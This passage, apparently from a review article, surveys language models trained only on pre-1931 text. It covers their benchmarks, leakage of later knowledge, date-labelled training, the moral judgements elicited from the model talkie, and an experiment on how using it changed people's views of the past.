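Fine-tuning might work better than instructions because it changes the model's weights. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on about 2,000 passages from 1905 to 1914, each paired with its continuation. The divergence fell to 0.002, slightly better than GPT-1914's score. But the judge model had learned only to estimate dates, which it could do from superficial features of style. A passage could have the right style for 1910 and still contain ideas from a century later.

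For a harder test, they chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently. One was an encyclopedia entry on Alsace, which then belonged to Germany. Another was about beriberi, a vitamin deficiency that many writers of the time blamed on a fungus. Passages describing places outside Europe often included racial generalisations. They wrote a question for each passage and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on most of the pairs, keeping the rest for testing.

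Three experts then judged whether answers were plausible for a writer in 1914. They accepted 48% of the answers from the original GPT-4o-mini, 64% from GPT-4o and 80% from the fine-tuned model. The experts agreed with each other 79% of the time, compared with about 54% expected by chance. All of them found the task difficult and often had to look up what people knew in 1914. Attitudes were also hard to judge, as in the question "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?"

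Because nobody had rated the authentic passages, it was hard to say how good 80% was. The researchers therefore gave a new group of experts four unlabelled answers to each question and asked them to pick the authentic one:

| Source of the answer | Times chosen | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 45 | 30% |
| Text from 1905 to 1914 | 83 | 56% |

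In the 128 cases where experts chose between the real passage and the fine-tuned model's answer, they chose the real passage 65% of the time. If the two had been indistinguishable, that figure would have been about 50%. The model's answers therefore fooled experts fairly often but not reliably.

Some prompted answers contained disclaimers that nobody in 1914 could have written, such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that". These appeared in up to 20% of a model's answers. The plausibility ratings did not penalise them, so the ratings probably overstate how well the models did.

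### A benchmark for the century before 1931

*Chronologic* extends this approach to 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930, including diaries, trial records, textbooks and novels. It avoids famous authors, whose work models might have memorised. In a check for memorisation, four models failed all 240 attempts to fill in obscure names from some of the books.

Each question comes with a description of its context, because people of the same period disagreed. One question is how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, according to Baman Das Basu, a nationalist historian writing in 1922. Basu's answer was that Indians had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote his minute on education. One of the wrong answers, which credits Macaulay, comes from a British government report of 1882, so it is a view from the period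 but not Basu's.

#### Scoring by likelihood

In likelihood scoring, researchers give a model the authentic answer and several wrong ones, and measure the probability it assigns to each, averaged over tokens. This requires access to the model's probabilities, so it works best with open models.

The base version of talkie, the model trained only on text from before 1931, did best. It chose the authentic answer on 39.5% of questions that required filling a gap in a passage and on 24.9% of those that required writing in a given context. A version with the same architecture but trained on web text scored 18.2% and 13.6%. Models trained on recent text sometimes did worse than random guessing because they assigned higher probability to wrong answers in modern prose than to authentic ones.

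An accurate model of this kind could provide something close to a distribution of survey responses for periods that had no surveys. A researcher could take a piece of advice from a 1910 conduct book and compare the probability the model assigns to it across dates, countries and genres. No model scored well enough on *Chronologic* to make that experiment trustworthy.

#### Scoring free answers

In free-generation scoring, the model writes its own answer. For 520 of the questions, another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, simply checks whether the answer is at least as good as the authentic one. The other 346 questions, including all those that ask for writing in context, call for finer distinctions. For these, Claude Sonnet 5 compares the answer with each authentic and wrong answer in turn, guided by a list of reasons for rejecting answers. A Bradley–Terry model, which resembles the rating system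 in chess, converts the wins and losses into a strength θ for each answer. The probability that answer i beats answer j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

One question is how an American army engineer in 1861 would have answered someone who thought rifled guns would replace all smooth-bore guns. Two authentic passages had strengths of 4.33 and 1.40, and GPT-4o's answer had −1.65. Under the formula, even the weaker authentic passage has a 95% chance of beating GPT-4o's answer. That answer predicted that both kinds of gun would coexist "until rifled technology matures further", which sounds like someone who already knows the outcome. The list of reasons for rejection includes too much confidence about the future of rifled guns.

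A final step converts strengths into scores, set so that an average authentic answer gets 90 out of 100 on these questions. GPT-4o's answer got about 16. These are some of the overall results:

| Model | Filling gaps | Writing in context | Knowledge and inference | Average date error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, assistant version | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 13 years too modern |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 79 years too modern |
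| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 28 years too modern |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 3 years too modern |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 | 2 years too old |
| GPT-5.4, wrong contexts | 83.7 | 54.3 | 85.9 | 4 years too old |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 7 years too modern |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 4 years too modern |

The top score for writing in context is 71.7, 18 points below the score of an authentic answer. The same models score above 90 on knowledge and inference, so lack of knowledge about the period is no longer the main obstacle.

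In the row for wrong contexts, GPT-5.4 received each question with a description that belonged to another. Its score for writing in context fell by 14 points, about twice as much as its other scores did. The model was therefore using the descriptions to decide what a particular kind of person would say, so a user who gives a vague or mistaken description of the speaker will probably get a worse answer.

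Talkie's free-form answers were better than GPT-4o's at writing in context but far worse than those of newer models, even though talkie had the best likelihood scores. Its assistant version had trouble with complicated instructions. It also tended to sound too modern for a given decade, perhaps because its training text includes more books from the end of the period than the beginning.

Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on period text raised its score for writing in context by 10 points but lowered its score for filling gaps by 27. A detector trained to spot machine-written imitations was also much worse at distinguishing the fine-tuned model's prose from authentic text. Because fine-tuning raised the detector-based score so easily, the paper introducing the benchmark advises against giving that score much weight.

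The judge is a present-day model, so it could share the misconceptions of the models it scores. Comparing each answer with authentic passages limits this risk. Six human readers also judged pairs of answers, most of them chosen to be close. They agreed with the automated ranking 69% of the time and with each other 67% of the time. Readers would prefer the answer of a model scoring 10 points higher only about 55% of the time, so small differences in the table mean little.

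### Caricature and modernisation

*Chronologic* reports that the remaining faults of the best models come less from sounding modern than from exaggerating how the past differed from present norms. Their nineteenth-century characters say "thee" and "thou" when real people of the time would not have, and the women are excessively pious.

Reasoning models usually recognised such faults, choosing authentic answers over their own poor ones 71% to 84% of the time. In an informal test, Claude Opus 5 identified an imitation of an 1871 fashion column. It pointed out that the passage ended with vague praise and named no fabric or type of sleeve, which a real columnist could hardly have avoided doing.

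Exaggerated piety is a mistake about values as well as style. Suppose that women invoke God in 40% of deathbed scenes in novels of the 1870s and in 5% of those in today's novels.

A model that modernises the past might write such lines in 12% of scenes, so λ, the fraction of the real change that it reproduces, would be 0.2. A model that caricatures the past might write them in 90% of scenes, for a λ of about 2.4. A historian who used the first model to study the decline of religious language would miss most of the change since the 1870s, and one who used the second would estimate it at more than twice its real size.

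Caricature is the harder error to catch in a single answer. A pious line could have appeared in a novel of the 1870s, so a judge could reasonably accept it. The error becomes clear only when someone counts such lines across many answers and compares the total with real novels. Free-generation scoring tests whether a model can produce one suitable answer, so a model can score well even if its answers don't vary as people's did.

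The two errors can also cancel out in an average. A model might give a colonial official modern views about race and make a clergyman's wife far too religious. Its average distance from present values could then be about right, even though it misrepresented both people.

Present-day models usually understate large changes in attitudes when estimating survey results, but they tend to exaggerate differences when writing as historical characters. These findings don't contradict each other, because they come from different tasks and periods. The contrast may arise because asking for a voice from 1870 prompts the model to make the period obvious, or because the model has learned a caricature from later writing, such as the myth that Victorians covered their piano legs. *Chronologic* does not test either explanation.

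### A parallel from old weather reports

Models can also judge old texts instead of writing new ones. Researchers who want to measure attitudes in thousands of letters may ask a model to score each letter. It is hard to check such scores without an agreed measure of the attitudes, but historical climatologists have one for temperature. Creanga and Dinu used it in their study of old weather quotations, where models' errors became warmer in later texts. This table gives the average error by period for three of their six models, on the scale from −3 to +3, with positive numbers for ratings that were too warm:

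| Date of the text | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek v4 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–1599 | −0.33 | −0.48 | −0.68 |
| 1600–1699 | −0.28 | −0.77 | −0.70 |
| 1700–1799 | −0.27 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| 1800–1849 | +0.46 | +0.35 | −0.02 |
| 1850–1899 | +0.60 | +0.26 | −0.01 |
| 1900–1949 | +1.01 | +0.59 | +0.20 |
| 1950–2000 | +0.81 | +0.11 | −0.52 |

Creanga and Dinu note that this trend has two possible explanations with very different implications. A model might infer roughly when a text was written and apply a reasonable expectation about the climate of that time, or it might drift toward present-day warmth whatever the text's date. Either would make errors warmer in later texts.

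The trend survived the removal of printed dates, which suggests drift toward the present. But all six models rated the weather of the 1600s too cold, which such drift does not predict. A model that associated old spelling with cold winters would make that error. Also, only the sample from before 1900 had an equal mix of cold, average and warm months, which could have affected the comparison with later texts.

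The same ambiguity would arise with attitudes. Suppose a model rates a vague letter from 1910 as more favourable to votes for women than it was. The rating might reflect present-day views, or the model might have inferred the date and used the fact that support was growing at the time. A historian might reasonably use a date this way to interpret an ambiguous source. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by giving the model the same letter with different dates. If the rating changed with the date, the model would be using an expectation about the era.

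Expectations about the era should also matter least when the text is explicit. Gemini rated a report of an ice jam in January 1942, one of the coldest months on the scale, at +2.5. Neither explanation justifies that error. Gemini also made large errors in the other direction, such as rating a heatwave in July 1997 at about −1.

Researchers who look only at correlation can miss errors of this kind. Gemini's ratings had a correlation of 0.32 with the experts' ratings, about the same as a simple method based on word frequencies, but its average error was nearly twice as large. Giving Gemini three similar quotations with expert ratings raised the correlation to 0.41 and lowered the average error from 1.72 to 1.44. Supplying letters that historians had already scored might help with attitudes in the same way.

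### Putting dates on the training text

Prompts and fine-tuning both start from a model that has already learned from text of mixed dates. Another approach is to put the date in the training text. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) described the problem with mixed dates as averaging. A model that reads in one place that the basketball player LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers and in another that he plays for the Lakers may end up with little confidence in either.

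Their solution was to add a prefix such as "year: 2014" to each example. The model then learns the probability P(y | x, t), where x is the surrounding text, y is the missing part and t is the date. In the earlier mixture formula, a date label would let a model learn the contemporaneous approval rate p and the retrospective rate q separately, without inferring dates from style.

Dhingra and colleagues further trained an existing model on news articles from 2010 to 2018, using the same number from each year so that recent articles would not crowd out older ones. They tested it on facts that change, such as which team a player belongs to. The scores measure how well the words of each answer match the correct one, from 0 to 100:

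| Training | Facts from 2010–2018 | Facts from 2019–2020 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dates | 28.1 | 19.8 | 26.6 |
| A separate model for each year | 28.5 | 21.8 | 27.3 |
| Dates as prefixes | 29.6 | 22.2 | 28.2 |

The labels helped only slightly, and the advantage shrank when the training articles covered 2004 to 2018. Dhingra and colleagues suggest that longer periods require larger models, because there are more dated facts to memorise.

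A later experiment with much older text found no benefit from date labels. In *Temporal Adaptation Techniques in Diachronic Language Modelling*, Dvorkina (2025) fine-tuned OLMo, an open model with one billion parameters, on English texts from 1710 to 1920. Some versions were trained on text labelled with its year or period, and one on unlabelled text. Fine-tuning lowered perplexity on unseen text from 19.4 to about 17.5 with or without labels. Giving the labelled versions the wrong date raised perplexity by at most 0.1, so the labels had little effect on their predictions.

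The difference probably arises because long passages contain many clues to their date. The spelling and vocabulary of a page from 1776 make a label almost redundant. A phrase such as "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for" contains no clue to the year, so the model needs the label. A question in present-day English about attitudes in 1776 also lacks the spelling and vocabulary of the period, so labels might help with values even though they did not help Dvorkina's models predict old prose. Neither experiment tested this, since one measured facts and the other measured text prediction.

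An alternative to labels is to train a separate model for each period. Dvorkina did this for three periods, and the models specialised. On text from 1850 to 1920, the model for that period had a perplexity of 16.7, compared with 20.4 for the model trained on 1710 to 1780. *TiMoE* (2025) combines models trained on text from successive periods. For a question with a given date, it uses only the models whose text comes from that date or earlier. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve models trained from scratch with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, each on about 100 billion tokens.

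Older periods have much less text, perhaps 18 billion tokens for the 1850s in a collection the size of talkie's. With date labels, a single model can still learn grammar and general knowledge from every period.

Labels for attitudes would also have to record when a text was written rather than the period it describes. The two dates are usually almost the same in news articles, so Dhingra and colleagues could treat them as one, but a tribute to King written in 2015 might describe 1966. Dating the tribute to 2015 would help a model separate later admiration from opinion at the time, whereas dating it to 1966 would teach the model that Americans admired King that year.

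## Models trained only on period text

Date labels help a model tell older text from newer text, but the newer text still shapes the model. Developers of period-only models exclude the newer text and train from scratch on the rest. With a perfect cutoff, nothing written later could affect the model's answers, but in practice some later knowledge gets in. Even if none did, it would still be unclear whose attitudes the model had learned.

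### How developers build them

Talkie, which Levine and colleagues released in April 2026, has 13 billion parameters (weights). *A Language Model from 1913* introduces TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and learned from text dated 1700 to 1913. The paper also describes Ranke-4B, a family of models that economic historians at the universities of Zurich and Cologne introduced in 2025. They trained these models on 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. A smaller model, TimeCapsule, has 1.2 billion parameters and learned from text dated 1800 to 1875.

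Old text is scarce, so TypewriterLM was trained for about 2.6 passes over its 54 billion tokens. It also uses a custom tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because a modern one would have brought in modern vocabulary.

The quality of the text is as much a problem as the quantity. Nothing from 1930 was published digitally, so optical character recognition (OCR) software or a typist had to transcribe every page in talkie's training set. Levine and colleagues compared models trained on different transcriptions of the same old texts. With the same amount of computation, a model trained on conventional OCR output reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Cleaning the OCR text with simple rules raised this to about 70%.

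### Where later knowledge gets in

Wrong dates are the most direct way for later text to enter a period corpus. TypewriterLM's makers filtered the Harvard books by the main date in the catalogue. For a journal or other series, that date can be the year it began. The series *Mineral Resources of the United States* began in 1882, so its later volumes passed the filter. One of them mentions the founding of Czechoslovakia, and TypewriterLM generated a statement that the country became a republic in 1918, five years after the cutoff. An earlier version of the model also generated a description of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which the makers traced to the journal of the House of Representatives, a series that began in 1789.

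A correctly dated book can contain later text, such as a new preface, an editor's footnote or a library's ownership stamp. The TypewriterLM team used fixed rules to remove stamps and catalogue numbers. Levine and colleagues trained a classifier to spot documents with anachronistic word sequences, but it missed some. An early version of talkie, with 7 billion parameters, identified Franklin Roosevelt as the president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws. The released version also has some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

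Better text recognition can make leakage worse. Newer OCR systems use language models to work out blurred text, which greatly reduces spelling errors. But these models learned from modern text, and Levine and colleagues found that the models sometimes inserted modern facts into old documents. Such systems can also replace old spellings with current ones. Levine and colleagues are therefore developing their own OCR system for historical text.

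Post-training is the hardest stage to keep free of modern influence, because period text contains no conversations with a chatbot. Levine and colleagues first turned old books with a regular structure, including etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, into requests and replies. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's answers to a range of requests and trained talkie on Sonnet's preferences. Sonnet's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained talkie on conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this inevitably made talkie's behaviour more modern. After post-training, the 7-billion-parameter version answered in numbered lists, like a web article.

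TypewriterLM's makers imposed a stricter rule. If V(p) is the set of words in an old passage p, and A is a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou", a program accepted an answer y based on that passage only if

every word of y is in V(p) ∪ A

The rule keeps modern vocabulary out of the answers, but modern models helped choose them. A language model ranked the candidates for the first 1,000 examples, and Claude Opus wrote the matching questions, which people then reviewed. This selection could favour period passages that sound reasonable today.

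### Testing for leakage

One way to test a cutoff is to measure how well a model predicts descriptions of events from different years. The usual unit is bits per byte, which is the model's total loss on a description, converted from natural logarithms to bits and divided by the length of the text:

BPB = loss / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

In a test on nearly 5,000 event descriptions from the New York Times, Talkie was worse at predicting descriptions of events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. A working cutoff should produce this pattern. However, the test would not reveal a small leak of later text, because its score averages over many events.

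*A Language Model from 1913* therefore also asked models directly about 1,744 events from Wikipedia's timelines. The strict test required the correct year and correct information that was not in the question, while the lenient test did not require the year.

| Model | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, lenient | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, assistant version | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
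| TypewriterLM, larger fine-tuning set | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| TimeCapsule | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Talkie's 0.9% is about nine events out of 1,025. Low figures in the last two columns are reassuring only if the model can recall events at all. TimeCapsule showed no leakage, but it also recalled almost nothing about its own period. TypewriterLM's lenient score after the cutoff is lower than talkie's, but it is a larger fraction of its score before the cutoff than talkie's is, so its training text is not obviously cleaner.

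Talkie's base version scored 2.9% on the strict test before the cutoff. Most of the rise to 34.5% probably came from learning to answer questions, though Claude's side of the conversations could also have supplied some facts.

Leaked values are harder to find than leaked events. An answer that mentions the Civil Rights Act must have come from later text, but an answer that approves of paid work for married women could reflect a view that some people held in 1913. It could also come from a misdated volume or a modern judge's preferences. The TypewriterLM paper warns that its tests could miss later social values, because finding them requires drawing out specific answers and judging each one.

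The damage from a leak depends on how much period text there is on the same subject. Let ℓ be the leaked share of the statements about a practice. With p and q as the approval rates in contemporaneous and retrospective text, the mixture formula becomes

E = (1 − ℓ)p + ℓq

With the invented values used earlier, p = 0.20 and q = 0.70, a 1% leak raises the estimate only to 0.205. But if writers at the time rarely discussed the practice, a few misdated volumes could supply half of the statements about it, and the estimate would be 0.45. Leakage therefore distorts the estimate most on subjects that people only later thought worth writing about.

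### A cutoff is not a date

*Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, an essay in the historian's newsletter Res Obscura, invites readers to imagine talking to "the collective consciousness of an era". Digital Humanities Now's 2026 summary of the essay notes that 1930 is only the latest date of talkie's training text. Much of that text is far older, so an answer from talkie may describe the opinions of 1880 as easily as those of 1930.

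TypewriterLM's definitions show this mixing. It described a "train" as cars behind a locomotive, but a "coach" as a covered vehicle drawn by two horses. For "matches", it gave only the sense of matching or adjusting things, although people had been lighting phosphorus matches for decades by 1913.

Period-only models also learn from retrospective text. A 1925 book about the 1850s is a retrospective account of that decade, even though it is contemporaneous evidence about 1925. Talkie learned from seventy years of later writing about the 1850s, including whatever writers of the 1920s found quaint or shocking about their grandparents. Its cutoff removes only the retellings written after 1930. A model that stops at 1860 would be better protected from retrospective distortion of 1850s attitudes, but it would have much less text to learn from.

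A family of models with different cutoffs, such as Ranke-4B, can help show how later text changes a model's account of an earlier period. If the 1913 and 1946 models described attitudes in 1900 differently, text from the intervening years would be a likely cause, since the models are otherwise similar.

### Talkie and its twin

Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of talkie on FineWeb, a collection of web text. The two models have the same architecture and were trained with the same amount of computation, so they must have processed roughly the same number of tokens. This makes the twin a much better comparison than a commercial chatbot, which is usually far larger and has had different post-training.

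If talkie averages over what people wrote, its estimate of attitudes just before 1931 should be close to the contemporaneous approval rate. The twin also learned from later accounts, so its estimate should have the error derived earlier for a reader who ignores dates. The difference between the two estimates would then equal that error, which is 47.5 points in the invented example where 5% of the statements are contemporaneous. A researcher could therefore estimate retrospective distortion by putting the same questions to both base models, without knowing how much of the web text was retrospective. Base models have had no post-training, so it could not explain any difference.

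The two training sets differ in more than their dates, which weakens this design. Talkie's text is full of scanning errors and consists largely of books, newspapers and official documents, while web text includes product pages and forum posts. If the twin gave a milder account of race relations in the 1920s, the cause might be later retellings, or it might be that forum users write differently from judges. Training a third model on web text with artificial scanning errors would deal with the first difference, but matching the genres would be harder.

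The style of the questions could also favour one model. Talkie does worse than its twin on standard tests, but removing questions that someone in 1930 could not have understood roughly halves the gap. The two perform similarly on language understanding and arithmetic. *A Language Model from 1913* tested the effect of style by asking models to choose the most sensible continuation of everyday scenes. It then rewrote the scenes in older prose, so that "baking cookies" became "baking biscuits at the hearth". TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36% to 40% with the rewritten scenes, while the accuracy of GPT-2 XL, a web-trained model from 2019, fell from 48% to 41%. Anyone comparing talkie with its twin should therefore ask each question in both styles.

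*Chronologic* reports that models trained only on historical text score highest when researchers measure the likelihood that models assign to authentic answers. But nobody seems to have published a comparison of talkie's and its twin's answers to questions about attitudes.

### What talkie answers to moral questions

Yakura and colleagues compiled the most systematic record of talkie's moral judgements as part of an experiment on how people see the past. They turned old survey questions into unfinished sentences, which talkie completed with a one-word judgement followed by a short reason. For example, a 1936 Gallup question about wives who earn money became a sentence about "a married woman taking a paying job".

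Talkie defended the death penalty for murder, saying that no punishment could be too harsh for so terrible a crime. It also called spanking a child justifiable and marriage between people of different races "unsuccessful", on the grounds that "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". In open conversation, users pointed out that it endorsed equality in general but not for particular groups.

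Yakura and colleagues chose each of these answers from 25 sampled completions of the same sentence, usually from the side that talkie took most often. They required the reason to support the verdict without merely repeating it, and they preferred answers that a present-day reader could guess. They did not edit the text. The samples on euthanasia and physical discipline were divided, which the chosen answers do not show.

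Small changes in wording greatly affected talkie's answers. When a sentence said a woman would "end a pregnancy", talkie responded as if this meant childbirth, so the researchers changed the phrase to "deliberately end a pregnancy". In an earlier version that used the word "because", talkie repeated its verdict as the reason, which it did not do with "The reason is that". A historian who relied on a single phrasing could mistake the effects of that phrasing for the morality of the period.

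GPT-5.5, the modern model in the study, took the opposite side on ten of the twelve topics. That figure exaggerates the general difference between the eras because of how Yakura and colleagues chose the topics. Eight came from Gallup questions first asked between 1936 and 1969, and four came from the General Social Survey, where they started with the questions on which American opinion had changed most. They describe the twelve as a sample of contested moral positions rather than of moral topics in general.

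GPT-5.5 also declined to take a side in 94 of its first 300 answers. The researchers then required it to choose, which made the contrast with talkie sharper than it would have been in ordinary conversation.

#### The check against early polls

Yakura and colleagues checked whether talkie took the same side as the majority in the earliest available poll on each of the eight Gallup topics, and it did on five. They consider the abortion comparison doubtful because the 1962 poll question concerned a specific case. Excluding that comparison, talkie matched the majority on five of seven topics.

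Eight topics are too few to support a firm conclusion, since random guessing would match at least five of the eight polls about 36% of the time. The polls also came from six to nearly forty years after talkie's cutoff, so a mismatch could mean that talkie was wrong about 1930 or that opinion had since changed. The check compared only which side was ahead, so a model that gave the majority view in all 25 samples would pass even if the public had been almost evenly split.

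A better check would compare the share of talkie's samples on each side of a question with the full response distribution in polls from the later 1930s. Ranke-4B models with later cutoffs would suit this even better, since their training text covers the first years of opinion polling.

Yakura and colleagues also leave it unclear which version of talkie produced the answers. In one passage they write that the historical model had no instruction tuning, and in another they refer to the instruction-tuned system that participants used. The base version would be better evidence of period attitudes, because Claude helped train the instruction-tuned version.

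### "Progress" and empire

Researchers can also examine the associations between words in a period-only model, as they do with word embeddings. Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026), in *TIMECAPSULE*, plotted TimeCapsule's representations of fifty terms connected with nineteenth-century ideas of civilisation and empire. They used t-SNE, which reduces vectors with many dimensions to two while trying to keep close neighbours together. "Progress" appeared near "dominion", "conquest", "empire" and "missionary", whereas in BERT, a model trained on modern text, it appeared near "improvement", "invention" and "machine".

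Grigorian and Yaghoobian conclude that Victorian writing tied the advance of civilisation to imperial rule, and that modern writing ties it to technology. The same fifty terms were available to both models, so the choice of terms alone cannot explain the result. But the models have different architectures, and their training texts differ in genre as well as date. Parliamentary and legal documents make up 37% of TimeCapsule's collection. Officials who governed an empire may have written about progress in terms of dominion more often than Victorian engineers or novelists did.

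A second result from the same study is less secure. "Time" scored 14.15 on a scale running from "nature" to "factory" in TimeCapsule and 6.67 in BERT, which Grigorian and Yaghoobian interpret as a trace of industrialisation. Both scores exceed 1, the maximum for a cosine, so they must depend on the length of the vectors. Vector lengths can differ between models for purely technical reasons, which would make the scores not comparable.

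Two literary scholars also sorted twenty passages into Victorian originals and TimeCapsule's imitations. They mistook genuine passages for machine-written ones 45% of the time. One rejected an extract from Dickens because it contained "brick-and-mortar", which he thought dated from the age of Amazon. Two readers are too few to establish an error rate, but the mistake shows that experts who judge whether a model sounds authentic can themselves be wrong about the past. Their approval is therefore no substitute for outside records.

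### Archives and populations

Poibeau (2026), in *What Do Historical Language Models Model?*, argues that even a model that had no leakage and perfectly reproduced the writing of its period would represent a surviving archive rather than past minds or populations. What such an archive contains depends on who could read and write, which genres they wrote in, and what later generations preserved.

Poibeau proposes a "validity ladder" that separates three kinds of claim. Applied to talkie's answer about interracial marriage, they might look like this:

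- **Textual:** books and newspapers from before 1931 usually describe such marriages as unhappy.
- **Discursive:** opponents of such marriages commonly argued that racial difference made harmony impossible.
- **Population-level:** most Americans in 1930 disapproved of such marriages.

Each claim needs evidence that the previous one does not. A researcher can check the textual claim against period documents that were not in the model's training data. Checking the discursive claim also requires knowing who made the argument, to whom, and what others replied. The population-level claim requires information about people who left no writing, which more text from the same authors cannot provide.

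#### Who is missing

Some of the gaps are easy to count. In TimeCapsule's collection, "he", "him" and "his" appear 218 million times, about five times as often as "she" and "her", which appear 43.7 million times. These counts indicate whose lives the documents were about, though not who wrote them. India appears almost as often as France, mostly as a place for Britons to govern, trade with, convert or defend. Grigorian and Yaghoobian point out that working-class people, colonised people and oral traditions are underrepresented. TypewriterLM's text comes almost entirely from the United States and Britain and leaves out the rest of the English-speaking world.

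Digitisation adds further gaps. *Whose News? Critical Methods for Assessing Bias in Large Historical Datasets*, a study of the British Newspaper Archive, traces political imbalances in the digitised Victorian press to the digitisation process. Broadstreet's *History LLMs* reports on a workshop where one speaker also raised the dominance of certain languages and unequal access to computing.

Historians have made the same complaint about talkie. Active History's *The Archive is Not a Toy* (2026) argues that talkie's makers used text that was easy to find instead of building a representative collection, and so risked reproducing the narrow views of certain people. Levine and colleagues plan to add other languages, partly to represent more perspectives. But for many groups there is little text to add, however carefully developers look for it.

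A short calculation shows how much this can matter. Let πᵍ be the share of group g in the population, sᵍ its share of the surviving text and aᵍ its approval of some practice. A model that reproduces the text perfectly will be wrong about the population by

Σ (sᵍ − πᵍ)aᵍ

Suppose 10% of people produced 90% of the surviving text, and 60% of that group approved of a practice, compared with 30% of everyone else. An estimate based on the text would put approval at 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 30 = 57%, while the true figure would be 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 30 = 33%. Training a model only on period text excludes later retellings, but it would not reduce this error because none of it comes from hindsight.

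If researchers knew which group each author belonged to, they could give underrepresented groups more weight. That would help represent women who published novels, but not farm labourers who wrote nothing that survives.

#### The case for simulated participants

In *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools*, Varnum, Baumard and colleagues (2024) propose that psychologists use historical models as stand-ins for participants from past societies. According to Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s*, they argue that in principle "responses from these faux individuals can reflect the psychology of past societies". Prairie Institute's *Call for PhD*, an advertisement for a doctoral project, extends the idea to populations of "virtual ancestors".

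Models trained only on period text appeal to researchers because psychologists can give questionnaires only to the living, and counting words in old books measures attitudes indirectly. Researchers can use a model to get answers to questions that no surviving author addressed, and they can put the same questions to models of several societies. For periods without polls, the alternative is often a historian's general impression, which rests on the same archive.

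This is a claim about a population, though, and a model's fluency is not evidence for it. Devereaux makes a related objection to text-based measures of past psychology. The steps that turn old texts into scores also determine which evidence counts as a success, so a measure can perform well without measuring what researchers want. Devereaux calls for conditions that would show a measure had failed. Predicting unseen pages from the same archive is a poor test by this standard, because those pages have the same gaps. The comparison with early polls is a proper test, but talkie's result of five out of eight is not enough to pass it.

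Stand-ins may be more reliable for measuring changes in opinion than for measuring its level. If approval rose by 10 points among both writers and non-writers in the example above, the text would show a rise from 57% to 67%, while the true figure would rise from 33% to 43%. The text would overstate approval by 24 points in both years but show the correct change. This depends on approval changing equally in both groups and on the mix of authors staying the same, but that mix changed as more people learned to read and write.

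Other uses do not require a claim about the whole population. Underwood and colleagues suggest an experiment on the "New Woman" novels of the late nineteenth century, which may have changed attitudes to marriage. Researchers could train one model with these novels and one without them, then compare how the two write about marriage. Any difference would show how the novels change a model's output and could suggest where to look for their influence on other authors.

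### The Time Machine experiment

In September 2026 Yakura and colleagues tested whether using talkie, a period-only model, would weaken the illusion of moral decline, the common belief that people used to be better. They randomly assigned 240 adults in the United States and Britain to use either talkie (121 people) or GPT-5.5 (119).

Participants first rated, from 1 to 7, how much people valued being kind, honest, nice and good today, about 20 years ago and about 100 years ago. They then talked with their assigned model and tried to guess how it would complete four of the twelve moral sentences. After each guess they received a score and could try again, up to three attempts in all. Finally, they talked with the model again and repeated the ratings.

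The researchers subtracted each person's rating of the past from their rating of the present, so a negative score means perceived decline:

| | Talkie, before | Talkie, after | GPT-5.5, before | GPT-5.5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of people 100 years ago | 5.49 | 4.66 | 5.54 | 5.39 |
| Rating of people 20 years ago | 5.62 | 5.24 | 5.65 | 5.45 |
| Perceived change over 100 years | −0.80 | 0.07 | −0.61 | −0.54 |

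The score for perceived change rose by 0.87 points in the talkie group and 0.08 in the GPT-5.5 group, a difference of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.15). Ratings of people today hardly changed, so participants had lowered their opinion of the past. The share who thought people valued morality less today than a century ago fell from 61% to 41% in the talkie group and from 54% to 50% in the GPT-5.5 group.

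Because participants were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that using talkie changed what they thought about the past, but it doesn't show that their new opinion was more accurate. They had no source on 1930 except the model, and a model that invented equally harsh opinions could have had the same effect. Yakura and colleagues state that such an experiment cannot establish what people in the past believed.

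The choice of topics probably strengthened the effect. Participants saw sentences about race, sex and punishment, several of them chosen because opinion had changed so much, and many then asked talkie about women's rights, racial equality and homosexuality. They were later asked to rate something different, how much people had valued kindness and honesty. Someone appalled by talkie's answer on interracial marriage might well give the whole period lower ratings. A conversation about helping neighbours or keeping promises could have left a better impression of the same people.

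Participants' ratings of people living 20 years ago suggest that this kind of spillover occurred. Talkie learned nothing about 2006, yet participants who used it lowered their ratings of that period more than those who used GPT-5.5. Yakura and colleagues suggest that participants adjusted their view of the years since 1930 to fit their lowered view of 1930 itself.

The comparison group leaves other explanations open. Participants in the talkie group knew they were using a historical model, and some may have guessed what the researchers expected. Talkie also differs from GPT-5.5 in size, style and ability. Yakura and colleagues suggest comparing talkie with its web-trained twin instead. They also suggest measuring the ratings again after a delay, since they took theirs only minutes after a single session.

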